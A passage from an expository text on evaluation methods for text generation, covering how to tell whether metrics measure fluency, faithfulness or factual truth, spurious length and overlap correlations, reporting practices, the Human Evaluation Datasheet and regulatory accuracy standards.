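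To tell whether a metric measures truth or fluency, a researcher needs outputs that have only one of the two, not more systems whose outputs tend to have both or neither. She may have to write these outputs herself. For example, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" is fluent but false, and "Eiffel Tower, in 1889 it open" is true but not fluent. A fluency metric should score the first sentence higher, and a truth metric the second. If a truth metric scores the first higher, its correlation with truth on ordinary outputs probably came from fluency.

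Another option is to test whether a metric adds anything to other measures. If adding a faithfulness metric to human fluency scores doesn't improve the prediction of human faithfulness scores, the metric contributes nothing specific to faithfulness.

### Length, overlap and perplexity

A metric's correlation with human scores can also come from some simple property of the text. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) found evidence that metrics that use a language model and need no human-written target may rely on word overlap, perplexity and length when scoring summaries and dialogue. For summaries, the metrics also made many errors when ranking the leading systems of the time. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) states the finding more strongly, saying these metrics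 often correlated better with such properties than with human scores.

A metric's frame can differ from the intended one without anyone noticing. A faithfulness metric is supposed to compare a summary with its article. If its scores mostly follow the summary's length, it in effect measures the output alone and would give nearly the same score for a different article. Word overlap does depend on the article, but a summary can reuse the article's words and still reverse their meaning.

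Suppose a metric correlates at 0.6 with human scores for faithfulness and at 0.8 with length, and the human scores correlate at 0.7 with length. The partial correlation between the metric and the human scores, holding length constant, is (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7)/√(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.09, so almost all of the original correlation came from length.

Longer summaries may really contain more errors, so we shouldn't automatically dismiss length as a predictor of faithfulness. But a metric that relies only on length will fail when a system writes long, faithful summaries. Durmus and colleagues showed that designing metrics to avoid relying on such properties can reduce the metrics' errors.

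### What papers say their metrics measure

Readers can check whether a metric and a human evaluation use the same frame only if the paper says what each is supposed to measure. In their survey of papers from 2020 to 2025, Yang and colleagues had two annotators read 50 papers that together mentioned 183 metrics. One annotator found a stated criterion for 28% of the metrics and the other for 36%, but both found one for only 21%. Only 6% of the papers stated a criterion for every metric.

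The most popular metrics were among the least explained. Papers gave a criterion for BLEU 12% of the time and for ROUGE 11%. Different papers used BLEU to measure coherence, relevance or whether a text had kept its original content. Coherence is a quality of the output alone, and keeping the original content is a quality relative to the input, but BLEU compares the output with reference texts and doesn't use the input.

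Researchers often don't check LLM judges against human evaluation as well. Of the 679 surveyed papers that used LLM judges, 254 (37%) made this comparison. Another 179 used both LLM judges and human evaluators without comparing their results, although in about three-quarters of these papers, both assessed at least one of the same criteria.

The survey also shows how easily a criterion's frame can be mistaken when only its name is considered. It collected 7,418 differently worded names of criteria and had a language model match them, from the names alone, to the 2025 taxonomy by Belz and colleagues. The model often placed "factual consistency" under factual truth, which has an external frame, but in research on summaries the phrase usually means agreement with the article. Two people rated a sample of the matches highly, with averages of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5, but no one can determine from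 a name alone what a text was compared with. The survey's counts of criteria are therefore useful for tracking which terms are popular, but less useful for working out which frames researchers used.

In their closing checklist, Yang and colleagues ask researchers to tie every metric to a named criterion and to validate LLM judges separately for each criterion. Following it would be a big improvement. But their example sentence is "We use QAFactEval to measure factuality", and QAFactEval checks a summary against its article. "Faithfulness to the article" would be more precise and would stop readers from taking the score as a measure of truth.

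### A datasheet that asks for the frame

Researchers who fill in the Human Evaluation Datasheet must state which of the three frames in the 2020 classification applies. The question has been in the datasheet since version 1.0, by Shimorina and Belz, and Belz and Thomson (2024) kept it and its three options in *HEDS 3.0*.

Researchers filling in version 3.0 also match their criterion to a standard one, such as those in the taxonomy. If the materials are inconsistent, the question evaluators were asked counts most, followed by the information they were shown, the definition, the training and finally the name. In a separate question, researchers report what evaluators could see during each assessment. A reader can compare the answers and notice, for example, that evaluators who were supposed to judge fluency from the output alone could also see the input.

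Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the experiment, as part of publicly registering the design. This matters for frames because a researcher who knows her results may be tempted to redescribe what she measured. If a metric correlates poorly with human scores for "accuracy" but well with scores for "relevance", she could decide afterwards that it was meant to measure relevance.

The frame question has no option for human-written targets, even though the taxonomy has a separate branch for them and, according to the datasheet, users can find the right answer by looking up their criterion in the taxonomy. A researcher whose raters compared summaries with a journalist's version would have to call the frame external. The question also doesn't cover which external source evaluators used. If one team checked biographies against a single encyclopedia article and another checked the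 same biographies against the whole web, both would tick the same box, even though they could get quite different scores.

### Checking compliance with regulations

Standard criteria may also have legal uses. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. It requires evaluations of some powerful models, and the European Commission has requested technical standards for checking compliance, including standards for different aspects of "accuracy". When Belz and colleagues described their taxonomy in September 2025, it wasn't yet clear what the required evaluations would involve.

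Under this proposal, the standards would refer to criteria from the taxonomy. A regulator would start with the question put to evaluators, identify the criterion that a developer's evaluation actually assessed, and check whether it matches the one in the standard. A company that uses another firm's system could run the same check. A developer would start from the standard and design an evaluation to fit it.

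If a rule required 70% of answers to be "accurate", the system that produced our second set of outputs would pass on faithfulness (75%) but fail on truth (65%), and the developer could honestly report either figure.

Matching the criterion wouldn't be enough, however. For relative factual accuracy, the standard would also have to name the source, or a developer could choose whichever one gave the best score. Evaluators can also answer a different question from the one they were asked, even if it is perfectly worded, so a regulator would need both the instructions and evidence of what influenced the scores.

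### Choosing, stating and testing a frame

These points suggest a short procedure:

1. *Ask what would make one of two systems better for its users.* Belz and colleagues recommend this starting point, and say that "the one with the higher BLEU score" is unlikely to be a useful answer. For a system that writes highlights from descriptions of holiday accommodation, better language and fewer misrepresentations are separate criteria. People can judge the language from the highlights alone, but need the descriptions to find misrepresentations.
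2. *Name the comparator exactly.* "Agreement with the supplied passage" and "agreement with the English Wikipedia of 1 April 2023" are clear. "Accuracy" is not.
3. *Mention the comparator in the question, and show evaluators only what they need.* LLM judges need this as much as people do, since they may use their own knowledge instead of the text they are given.
4. *Validate the metric against human judgements in the same frame.* Include outputs on which other frames would give a different verdict, and publish the counts as well as the correlation or kappa.
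5. *Predict which changes should affect the score, then make them.*

The last step works even without human labels. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows it from economists who ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a nature reserve. Nobody knows the true value, but people shouldn't offer less for the whole reserve than for one part of it, so survey answers that break this rule are suspect.

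For a text, the frame determines the predictions. In this example, output A is "It opened in 1899", the input is the original Eiffel passage, and the target is "It opened in 1889". The table shows how each change should affect four criteria.

| Change | Fluency | Faithfulness | Factual truth | Likeness to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage now says 1889 | none | lower | none | none |
| The target now says 1899 | none | none | none | higher |
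| The output now says 1889 | none | lower | higher | higher |
| The output now says "openned" | lower | none | none | lower |

Each criterion has its own pattern, so a researcher can compare a metric's score changes with all four columns. If the score from a supposed faithfulness metric stays the same when the passage changes but rises when the date in the output is 1889, the metric is measuring factual accuracy. If the spelling mistake lowers the score, the metric is also measuring writing quality. One sentence could give a misleading result by chance, so she should make the same changes to a few hundred outputs and repeat the test whenever the systems or their inputs change.
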